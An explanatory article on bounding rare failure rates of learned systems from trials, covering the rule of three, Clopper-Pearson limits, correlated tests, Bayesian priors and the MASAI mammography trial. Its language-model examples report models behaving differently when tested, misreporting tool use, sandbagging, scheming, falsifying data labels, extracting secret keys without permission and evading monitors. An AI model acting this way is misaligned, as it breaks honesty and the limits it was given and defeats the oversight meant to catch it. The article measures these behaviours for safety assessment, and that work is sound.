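# Bounding rare failures of deployed learned systems that trials do not reveal

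## What a rare failure is and why a trial can miss it

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include image classifiers, speech recognisers and the language models behind chatbots. Before release, developers put such a system through a trial, which here means any test before general use whose outcomes somebody checks, such as a benchmark run, a clinical study or a season of road tests. A system can pass its trial without an error and still fail once in every ten thousand uses. If people then use it millions of times, it will fail hundreds of times. Regulators, hospitals and developers would therefore like a defensible upper bound on how often the released system could fail.

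A failure is an output that breaks a stated requirement in one use, whether or not anyone notices. Engineers often use a somewhat wider definition. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) counts any departure from correct service as a failure, even when the program meets its written specification but the specification is inadequate. This definition is closer to what users care about, but counting failures requires a rule for what qualifies, and a stated requirement provides one. As a result, the count omits any harm that nobody thought to write a requirement against.

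Engineers can check conventional software partly without running it, by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and, for some properties, proving that the code is correct. They can't trace requirements this way in a learned component. Its specification, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), is a set of training examples that will always be incomplete, and formal proof methods do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

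### An invented X-ray classifier

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company builds a classifier that reads chest X-rays and flags the ones that need a doctor at once. It must flag every collapsed lung, and failing to flag one is a serious miss. The company tries the classifier on 3,000 patients and finds no serious misses. Hospitals then use it on 3 million patients a year.

The hospitals need to know the residual failure rate, which is the probability that one use of the released system fails, after all testing and correction. The released system may differ from the one tested. If the company retrains the classifier after the trial to fix some lesser problem, the 3,000 clean results apply only to the old version, and the new one may have faults that the old one lacked.

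The rate also depends on who comes through the door. The distribution of use is the mix of inputs that a system meets once it is in service, and engineers call a mathematical description of it an operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use it to define the failure rate of a classifier:

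λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Op(x) describes how likely x is to be the next input. With a finite list of possible inputs the integral becomes a sum, and the formula amounts to adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the classifier fails. (A language model can answer the same question correctly on one occasion and wrongly on the next. For such a system I(x) becomes the probability of a failure on input x.)

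Suppose the X-ray classifier misses every collapsed lung that lies partly behind a metal implant, makes no other serious misses, and 1 in 10,000 of the X-rays it reads in use shows such a case. Its residual failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. At a heart clinic where such cases are ten times as common, the same software has a rate of 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about conventional programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They wrote that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they really mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

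### The arithmetic of scale

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, each patient in the trial has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding a serious miss. If the patients are independent of one another and come from the same mix as the patients in use, the chance that all 3,000 avoid one is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. In use, the same rate would produce about 300 serious misses a year among 3,000,000 patients.

Nothing has gone wrong with the trial here. It is simply short, since one year of use is as long as a thousand such trials, and a failure that turns up on average 300 times in the year turns up on average 0.3 times in 3,000 patients. The same calculation for other rates gives:

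| Residual failure rate | Chance of no serious miss among 3,000 trial patients | Average number of serious misses among 3 million patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 30 |

A trial with no failures is therefore good evidence against the first row, but it barely helps distinguish the last two rows, which differ tenfold in their effect on patients.

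*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the example of a catastrophic language model failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. By the arithmetic above, a test with 1 million simulated conversations would miss it about nine times in ten. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily.

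The failures that survive until release tend to be the rare ones. Testers find a fault by seeing it cause an error, so they first remove the faults that cause errors often. Littlewood and Strigini describe this as a law of diminishing returns in debugging: as a program becomes more reliable, the next failure takes longer to appear, and fixing it improves reliability less. They cite data on some large conventional systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Across 5,000 copies running at once, each of those faults would cause an error about once a year.

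Language models also have rare failures that a trial can miss, though for a different reason. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) notes that undesirable outputs are often common in a freshly trained model, and that developers then use further training and guardrails to make them improbable. This also makes them harder to find in a test. The paper argues that these models are used so widely that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent afterwards.

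### Three reasons why a failure stays hidden

The table illustrates one reason a trial can miss a failure, which is that it has too few cases. Patients of the relevant kind were eligible, so the failure could have occurred in the trial, but by chance it did not. More patients would make such a miss less likely. With 30,000 patients instead of 3,000, a classifier with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of showing no failures. Where adding patients is expensive, the company can look for ways to learn more from each one, which also provides more information of the same sort.

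A larger trial will not reveal a failure that occurs only in kinds of cases the trial leaves out. Suppose the company recruited its 3,000 patients from outpatient clinics, where people stand in front of a fixed X-ray machine, but hospitals also use the classifier in intensive care, where staff X-ray patients in bed with a portable machine. If the classifier fails only on the portable images, a trial of 30,000 outpatients will miss the failure just as the trial of 3,000 did. Statisticians call this difference between the mix of cases in the trial and the mix in use distribution shift. The National Academies describe it as a frequent problem for medical imaging systems that developers train on data from a university hospital and then install in a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. The remedy is to include cases from the places where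 the system will be used, or to correct for the difference if its size is known.

Developers commonly test language models on prompts that staff have written by hand, generated artificially or picked because they are likely to cause trouble, and these prompts bear little resemblance to ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues add that a model sometimes detects from the prompt that it is being tested and then behaves differently. A test prompt can therefore match a real request in subject and difficulty and still produce a different output.

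Finally, the failure may have occurred during the trial without anyone recognising it. The radiologists who mark the company's trial look at the same images as the classifier. If a collapsed lung is so faint that the classifier overlooks it, they may overlook it too, and the miss is then recorded as agreement. If the radiologists notice only half of the classifier's misses, the chance of a clean record at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 rises from 74% to 86%. If they notice none, the record stays clean however many patients take part and however closely they match the patients the classifier will see in use. To detect these misses, the company needs verified outcomes, which are cases where someone has established the correct answer independently of the system, for instance with a CT scan or by following the patient for a few weeks.

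Failures can also go unrecognised in outputs other than faint images. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects examples, including a New York lawyer who in 2023 filed a brief with six court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The citations looked like any others, and his review gave him no way to tell real cases from invented ones. The paper's starkest example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, which was not a learned system. It produced false discrepancies in the accounts of local branches, and more than 700 people who ran those branches were wrongfully prosecuted. Auditors assumed the software's output was correct and checked everything else against it, so their audits could not reveal that the output was wrong.

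Competent checkers can miss a failure because they are looking for something else. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", a behaviour that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had carried out a search. A checker who looked only at whether the sum was right could have passed all of those answers.

All of these trials report zero failures, so judging what that result is worth requires knowing how each trial was run. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool the results of medical trials, tells them to ask of any trial that found no harm how thorough the search for harm was, and how many patients the trial followed and for how long. Whether the trial matched the conditions of use is a separate question. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing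 of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) also treats these questions separately. Its basic setting assumes that test inputs come from the distribution of use and that the tester can always tell whether an output is a failure, which leaves only the number of cases in doubt. The paper then drops each assumption separately.

### How often, how bad and how sure

This arithmetic doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. Three hundred missed collapsed lungs a year could mean deaths, whereas 300 missed traces of an old, healed rib fracture would hardly matter, but a single overall error rate would count them the same. Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Dong and colleagues note that not every misclassification affects safety, and add that the statistical reasoning is the same for all failures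 and for the dangerous ones alone. Severity matters before the counting, when someone decides which failures to count together, and afterwards, when someone decides how low the rate has to be.

The failure rate has to be very low for the worst outcomes. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. A critical system that just met this requirement would have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini did not think the requirement excessive, since an aircraft is likely to carry many such systems.

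A figure for a failure's rate can be one of two kinds, which are easy to confuse. One kind, an estimate, is a best guess at the true rate and may be too high or too low. The X-ray trial found zero failures in 3,000 patients, so the obvious estimate is a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. The estimate can also be too high by chance. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is about a 22% chance that the trial contains exactly one miss, which would make the obvious estimate 1 in 3,000, more than three times the true rate.

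An upper limit is the highest failure rate still compatible with the observed results at a stated confidence, usually 95%. For a trial with no failures, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, here 1 in 1,000. As the top row of the table shows, if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a trial of this size would find no failures only about one time in twenty. At any higher rate, that would happen less often. A hospital group that plans by the upper limit has to allow for 3,000 serious misses a year, although the true figure in this invented case is 300. The plan is this pessimistic because 3,000 patients are too few to set a tighter limit. The limit is safe to plan by only if the trial's patients resembled the hospitals' patients and the radiologists recognised every miss.

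## What a trial can prove about rare failures

The limit of 1 in 1,000 for the invented X-ray trial comes from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that one use fails, and n the number of cases in the trial. Each case goes right with probability 1 − p, so if the cases are independent of one another, all n go right with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

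(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% describes how the method performs over many trials. If a system's failure rate is above 3/n, a trial of n cases has less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. The 95% is not the probability that this particular classifier's rate is below the limit. That probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before the trial, as judged from earlier evidence such as road testing.

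Planners can run the equation backwards to find how large a trial must be. Ivrissimtzis, Houliston and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, do this for software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkout tills. To show with 95% confidence that it waves through fewer than 1 in 20 under-age customers, they need about 60 under-age faces and no errors. Lowering the limit to 1 in 200 takes 600 faces, and 1 in 500 takes 1,500. For the much lower rates that matter in mass use, the numbers are:

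| Upper limit wanted | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed if one fails | Time to collect the failure-free cases, at 1,000 checked cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 8,200 years |

### When the trial does find failures

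With one failure or more, the same reasoning applies to a slightly longer formula. The upper limit is now the value of p at which a trial would show k failures or fewer only one time in twenty, where k is the number that occurred:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases fail. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this limit, now named after them, in 1934. It is exact in the sense that it uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when failures are few. Setting k to 0 gives back the rule of three.

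| Failures in the trial | Upper limit | Upper limit for 3,000 cases | Upper limit divided by the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1 in 630 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1 in 480 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1 in 285 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1 in 177 | 1.7 |

A single failure raises the limit by more than half, to 4.7/n. That limit applies only to the version tested, so a developer who finds and fixes the cause needs to run a new trial on the repaired version rather than report the original trial as free of failures.

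Published papers often give a two-sided 95% interval instead, which leaves 2.5% at each end. Its upper limit is somewhat higher than the limits in the table, and with no failures it is 3.7/n.

### Reading a reported zero

Developers of language models often report that a bad behaviour occurred in 0% of a test's rollouts (complete sampled outputs or courses of action). In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object that "zero is not a rate". For example, they cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who trained OpenAI's o4-mini model against scheming and then saw no misgrading, a kind of dishonest behaviour, in 2,800 rollouts. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.11%, or about 1 in 930. At that upper limit, a million such tasks would produce about 1,070 instances of misgrading.

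OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, reports no failures of the most severe kind in a larger sample. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace, and used another model to rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. No task was rated 4, the level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, which gives an upper limit of 0.0055%, or 1 in 18,000, on the rate of such failures. Thirty-four tasks were rated 3 or higher, for actions such as pulling a secret key out of a running service without permission. That is an observed rate of 0.063%, and because there were 34 failures to count, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 0.083% is only a third higher.

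An observed failure rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate unless the number of runs is known. OpenAI measured how often Astra did various kinds of damage in simulated offices, with and without a standing instruction to ask the user before risky steps. The results table has 0.0% in several places but does not give the number of runs. The rate of service disruption was 0.0% without the instruction and 0.3% with it. The instruction is unlikely to have made the model more disruptive, so the true rate was probably above zero in both cases, and the runs without the instruction happened not to show it.

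### What the limit assumes

The figure of 3/n holds only if the test cases are independent, the tested system is the released one, the test cases follow the same distribution as cases in actual use, and somebody recognises every failure. Trials of learned systems commonly violate each of these conditions, and the resulting error can often be calculated.

Independence fails when cases come in groups. Suppose the 3,000 X-rays in the invented trial came from 300 patients with ten images each. If the classifier reads one image of a patient correctly, it will probably read the other nine correctly too, so they add little. Survey statisticians convert such a sample into an effective sample size:

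n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between two cases in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. Nobody can measure ρ from a trial without failures, so the cautious choice is to set it to 1 and count the 300 patients instead of the images, which gives an upper limit of 1%.

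Repeated runs of a language model are a common case of this. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran Astra on one simulated research task 20,000 times, with a prompt that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and OpenAI reports that the model never falsified a data label. The runs may well be independent samples of Astra's behavior on that prompt, and they limit its rate of falsification there to 0.015%. But because they all used the same prompt, they count as only one sample of the prompts people might write.

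Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons to expect this. Inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together, so a system that encounters them can fail repeatedly before it moves on to other inputs. A first error can corrupt a program's internal state and make another error more likely. A self-driving car may make a series of mistakes after driving conditions suddenly change.

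Their model is a chain in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous use failed. If r is the probability that another failure follows a failure, then failures come in bursts with an average length of 1/(1 − r). For small p, the probability of a clean record is about e^(−np(1 − r)), compared with e^(−np) for independent cases. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of 3/(n(1 − r)). If the average burst is ten failures long, r is 0.9, and 3,000 consecutive clean cases support a limit of 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 for independent cases.

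An assessor usually suspects that failures cluster but cannot measure the clustering. Salako and Zhao work out the least confidence such an assessor can justify, and find that assuming independence is harmless in some situations but makes the claim too optimistic in others. In certain scenarios, a run without failures supports less confidence than a run with a few. This is probably because a long clean run is consistent with both a good system and a poor one that fails in rare, long bursts, whereas scattered single failures are evidence against bursts.

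The system has to stay fixed as well. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic on a check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from a mixture that included the final model and two partly trained snapshots of it. If a quarter of the transcripts came from the final model, only 250 would be relevant to the released system. Finding no sandbagging would then limit its rate only to 1.2%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 relevant transcripts would give.

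Tuning on the test cases also changes the system. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues collect the software's age estimates for the under-age faces, then set the cut-off just above the highest one, so that every product passes. They warn that this could make the reliability claim optimistic. The limit of 3/n still holds if there is only one cut-off and the faces are independent, because the chance that all n estimates fall below a level that a share p of under-age faces would exceed is still (1 − p)^n. It no longer holds if the developer also tries several models, or adjusts other settings on the same faces until the errors disappear.

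A trial's result depends on the prompts it uses, because small changes in wording can greatly change a language model's failure rate. When Apollo ran the same data-labelling task with a baseline prompt that left out the explanation of harm, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), eleven times the upper limit from the clean runs. The UK's AI Security Institute found a larger gap in simulated hacking challenges. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI states that its simulation of staff coding tasks is not a direct measure of safety in outside use, because the two kinds of traffic differ. A later section covers how to correct for such differences.

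If checkers notice only a share d of the failures, the trial limits p × d, so the limit on p is 3/(nd). The X-ray trial's limit doubles to 1 in 500 if the radiologists notice half the misses. For Astra's zero at level 4, d is the detection rate of a monitoring model that reads Astra's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and d can't be calculated because nobody has a count of real level-4 cases. If the monitor caught one in ten, the limit would be 0.055% instead of 0.0055%.

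### Wrong reference answers and small groups

To count failures, a trial compares each output with a reference answer, such as a radiologist's reading. Reference answers also contain errors, which keep the upper limit on the failure rate above some minimum no matter how many cases the trial includes.

Suppose 1 in 100 reference answers is wrong. A perfect system will disagree with those answers and appear to fail about 30 times in 3,000 cases, giving an upper limit of 1.4%. With 3 million cases it will appear to fail about 30,000 times, and the limit levels off at about 1%. Usually an expert re-examines each disagreement and discards those where the reference was wrong. This removes the false alarms but misses cases where the system and the reference make the same mistake, because those cases produce no disagreement. A system can only be wrong if it disagrees with the reference or if the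 reference is wrong. So if n cases produce no disagreements, the failure rate is at most 3/n plus the error rate of the reference. If radiologists overlook something in 1 of every 1,000 images, a comparison with their readings can't support a limit below 1 in 1,000, even if it finds no disagreements.

Limits for part of the population are wider because fewer cases bear on them. A group that makes up 5% of the 3,000 patients has 150 members. If none of them suffers a miss, the upper limit for the group is 2%. For a group that makes up 1%, it is 9.5%, and for a group with no members in the trial, it is 100%. Each 95% limit has up to a one in twenty chance of being too low, so to be 95% confident in the limits for 20 groups all at once, an analyst has to use about 6/n for each, where n is now the number of trial patients in the group.

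### Rates too low to test

Engineers set requirements for aircraft similar to the limit of 1 in a billion in the last row of the first table, though they count hours instead of uses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that testing cannot show that software meets such a requirement. They use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10^−7 an hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating even a rate of 10^−7 takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years for a single copy of the program.

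Butler and Finelli's main example is a system with a 10^−9 probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10^10 hours before failing. Seeing one failure would therefore take, on average, about 1.1 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. They say fault-tolerant flight systems are so expensive that tests can rarely use more than ten copies.

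Engineers had hoped to get around this with reliability growth models. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault, repeat the process, and extrapolate from a curve fitted to the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 at the first stage of repair to 0.0008 at the sixth. At that pace, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take 340,000 years. Across the experiment's six programs, this wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The model saves some testing, but not nearly enough, and it assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

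Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives one input a day in service, but that testers can run ten times a second, needs only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. They add that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. This limits testing for many learned systems that seem to fit the exception. A computer can run an X-ray classifier on millions of stored images in a few days, but the test can count only the answers that have been verified.

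Littlewood and Strigini, whose work on debugging came up earlier, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose an assessor begins with no view about the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the assessor's weight on each λ is proportional to e^(−λt), the probability of such a record. Averaging the chance of another t clean hours over those weights gives:

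∫ e^(−2λt) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = (1/2t) / (1/t) = 1/2

After a period without failures, the chance that an equally long period will also be failure-free is about one half. For a further period x times as long, the same calculation gives a chance of 1/(1 + x). After 3,000 X-rays without a serious miss, the chance of none in the next 3,000 is about one half, and the chance of none in the next 3 million is about 1 in 1,000. For a 95% chance of a year without a serious miss, the hospitals would need a failure-free record 19 times as long as the year, or 57 million patients. An assessor with good reason to expect a low failure rate from the start can claim more, but part of the claim then rests on that reason and not on the trial.

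### A real trial: AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial, one of the largest randomised trials of a medical AI, illustrates these limits. In Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the procedure that MASAI tested, an AI system first rated each examination. One radiologist then read those with a low rating and two read those with a high rating, and the system marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the AI-supported procedure or to standard double reading, and excluded 19 from the analysis.

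The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. This is a better check than a comparison with radiologists' readings, because a cancer that both the system and the radiologist missed will often become apparent within that time. The researchers decided in advance to call the new procedure non-inferior if they could be 95% confident that its interval cancer rate was less than 20% above the standard procedure's rate.

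ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

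The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of the interval is below 1.20, so the procedure passed. ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That is the best estimate, but the interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. An interim analysis found that the procedure cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial established that the procedure is not much worse than double reading, but it is still unknown whether it prevents interval cancers.

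Interval cancers are a safer measure of misses than the share of cancers found at screening. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 may have been slow cancers that would have surfaced later or never, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI than with double reading, with a 95% interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The last figure is an upper limit on average harm. In a programme that screens a million women, AI would add at most 280 interval cancers, while the best estimate is 210 fewer. This limit is unusually solid because women were assigned at random to have their images read with AI, so it does not depend on knowing why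 some cancers were missed or on assuming that the two groups were alike.

The trial's limit on interval cancers applies to an average, so it does not rule out a rare type of miss. Suppose the AI procedure causes a new kind of miss in 1 of every 10,000 women, perhaps because a low rating makes the single radiologist less attentive to one unusual type of tumour. Among 53,043 women, that would add about five interval cancers. The difference between two groups of this size varies by about 13 by chance, so five more would not be noticeable. The total would even fall if the AI helped to prevent ten others. In a million women, the same fault would cause 100 misses. A doctor who checked all 82 interval cancers for this type and found none could set an upper limit of 3/53,043, or about 1 in 17,700, on its rate, but would have to know what to look for.

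Failures confined to a rare subgroup are even harder to detect. One per cent of the women in the AI group is about 530 people, and at the standard rate 0.9 of them would be expected to develop an interval cancer. If the AI procedure doubled the rate for these women, the expected number would be 1.9, a difference too small to detect. Even with no interval cancers among the 530, the upper limit on the rate would be 5.6 per 1,000, more than three times the standard rate. The researchers collected no information on race or ethnicity, so the trial cannot set even a wide limit for groups defined that way. ecancer also notes that the trial was limited to one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system, and radiologists with moderate to high experience.

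MASAI also does not bound the failure rate of the AI system when it works without radiologists. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the interval cancers are those that the radiologists and the system together missed. A cancer that the system rated as low risk but the radiologist caught counts as a success. A hospital that let the system clear low-risk mammograms by itself would be using a different procedure, whose failure rate the trial did not measure. Gommers said that the results do not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

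### Can a trial stand in for an explanation?

None of the MASAI figures depends on knowing how the AI system arrives at its ratings. Researchers disagree about whether doctors should accept a system without that knowledge. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that they should, because they already do so with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium although its mechanism is still uncertain. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so London thought that preferring a less accurate system because people can explain it would harm patients.

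Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar position from the technical side in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They examined software-generated explanations of a neural network's output, such as a heat map of the areas of an X-ray that influenced it. A heat map doesn't show what about those areas mattered, and a doctor can easily assume the output was based on good reasons. They concluded that such explanations cannot provide reassurance about a decision for an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a more direct protection.

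In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts explanations produced after the fact, but she draws the opposite conclusion, that developers should build models people can follow from the start. She disputes that this generally reduces accuracy. Supporters of her view often cite a case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The mistake would have improved the model's score on a test against the same records, but the researchers found it because they could read the model's rules.

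MASAI supports London's argument for average effects. It puts an upper bound of 1 in 3,600 women on the added harm, whatever the cause, without anyone having to explain a rating, and no explanation could have produced that figure. A randomised trial of the pneumonia model would also have exposed its fault if enough patients with asthma had taken part, though some of them might have died as a result.

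The comparison with drugs is weaker for rare harms, because a drug trial of the same size is just as likely to miss them. For example, doctors had used aspirin for some eighty years before they connected it, around 1980, with Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children. Long use by a great many patients exposed that harm, and a new AI system has no comparable history of use.

The critics have the stronger argument about choosing which cases to test. A trial of 3,000 ordinary patients will usually miss the invented X-ray classifier's blind spot for collapsed lungs behind metal implants. An engineer who understood the classifier well enough to suspect implants could collect 3,000 of these images and test them separately, which would reveal the fault at once. If the company then repaired it and the new version passed a fresh trial on 3,000 such images, the upper limit on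 the failure rate within the group would be 1 in 1,000, and the group would contribute at most 1 in 10 million to the overall failure rate. Establishing that 1 in 10 million limit with unselected patients would take 30 million of them. However, the gain applies only to the suspected cause, and faults that nobody has thought of remain under the general limit of 3/n.

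## Using prior evidence and operating experience

The 3/n limit leaves out what people knew about a system before its trial. Two X-ray classifiers that each complete 3,000 cases without a failure get the same limit of 1 in 1,000, even if one is a minor revision of a program that hospitals have relied on for years and the other is a student project. Bayesian assessment also uses the earlier evidence. Before the trial, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and these probabilities are called the prior. After the trial, the assessor multiplies each one by the chance that a system with that failure rate would produce the trial's result, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

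Suppose that of every 1,000 classifiers developed in a certain way, 900 fail on average once in 100,000 uses and 100 fail once in 10,000. If each is tested on 10,000 cases, a better one has a 90.5% chance of no failures and a worse one has a 36.8% chance. About 814 better ones and 37 worse ones would then pass without a failure, so a classifier that passes is 96% likely to be one of the better ones. The rule of three can't give such a probability for a single system.

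In practice, assessors don't know that only two failure rates are possible, or what those rates are. A full prior needs a probability for every rate between 0 and 1, and hardly anyone has evidence that detailed. A common shortcut is to treat all rates as equally likely, but that puts a 90% probability on rates above 1 in 10, which nobody believes of a product that is ready for sale. After 3,000 clean cases, this prior gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming little, gives 1 in 1,560. The limits differ only because the priors do. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that the choice of prior does little harm when there are many failures, but can seriously distort the answer when there are few or none.

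### The worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference is an alternative that requires much less of the assessor, who states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some target ε. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least support to the claim being tested, that the failure rate is at most b.

When the trial has no failures, it's easy to see which prior that is. The share θ all sits at exactly ε, the highest rate that the assessor's statement permits, where a clean record is least likely. The rest sits just above b. A system there breaks the claim, but by so little that it has the best possible chance of getting through the trial. The confidence that the rate is at most b is then at least:

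θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

The example of 1,000 classifiers above uses this formula with θ = 0.9, ε = 10^−5, b = 10^−4 and n = 10,000. With the same trial results, lowering θ to 0.5 reduces the confidence from 96% to 71%.

| Confidence θ before the trial | Confidence after 10,000 clean cases | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 57,000 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 33,000 |
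| 0.9 | 96% | 8,300 |
| 0.95 | 98% | 0 |

Under the rule of three, supporting the same claim takes 30,000 clean cases. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the rate is below ε = 10^−5 needs just over a quarter as many. One who starts with 95% confidence needs no trial, because that already implies 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^−4. No trial, however long, can support a claim tighter than ε, because the assessor gave no reason to expect a lower rate.

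The method gives a conservative answer only to the question for which its worst prior was chosen. A hospital might instead want to know the chance that the system will make no serious miss in its next 10,000 patients, which requires a different worst prior. According to Zhao and colleagues, reusing the worst prior from one question for another always gives an over-optimistic answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the answer for future failure-free use and describes the method's conservatism as relative rather than absolute.

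### Driverless cars

The best-known calculation of this kind for a learned system is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study of how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as an independent trial, driverless cars would have to travel 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

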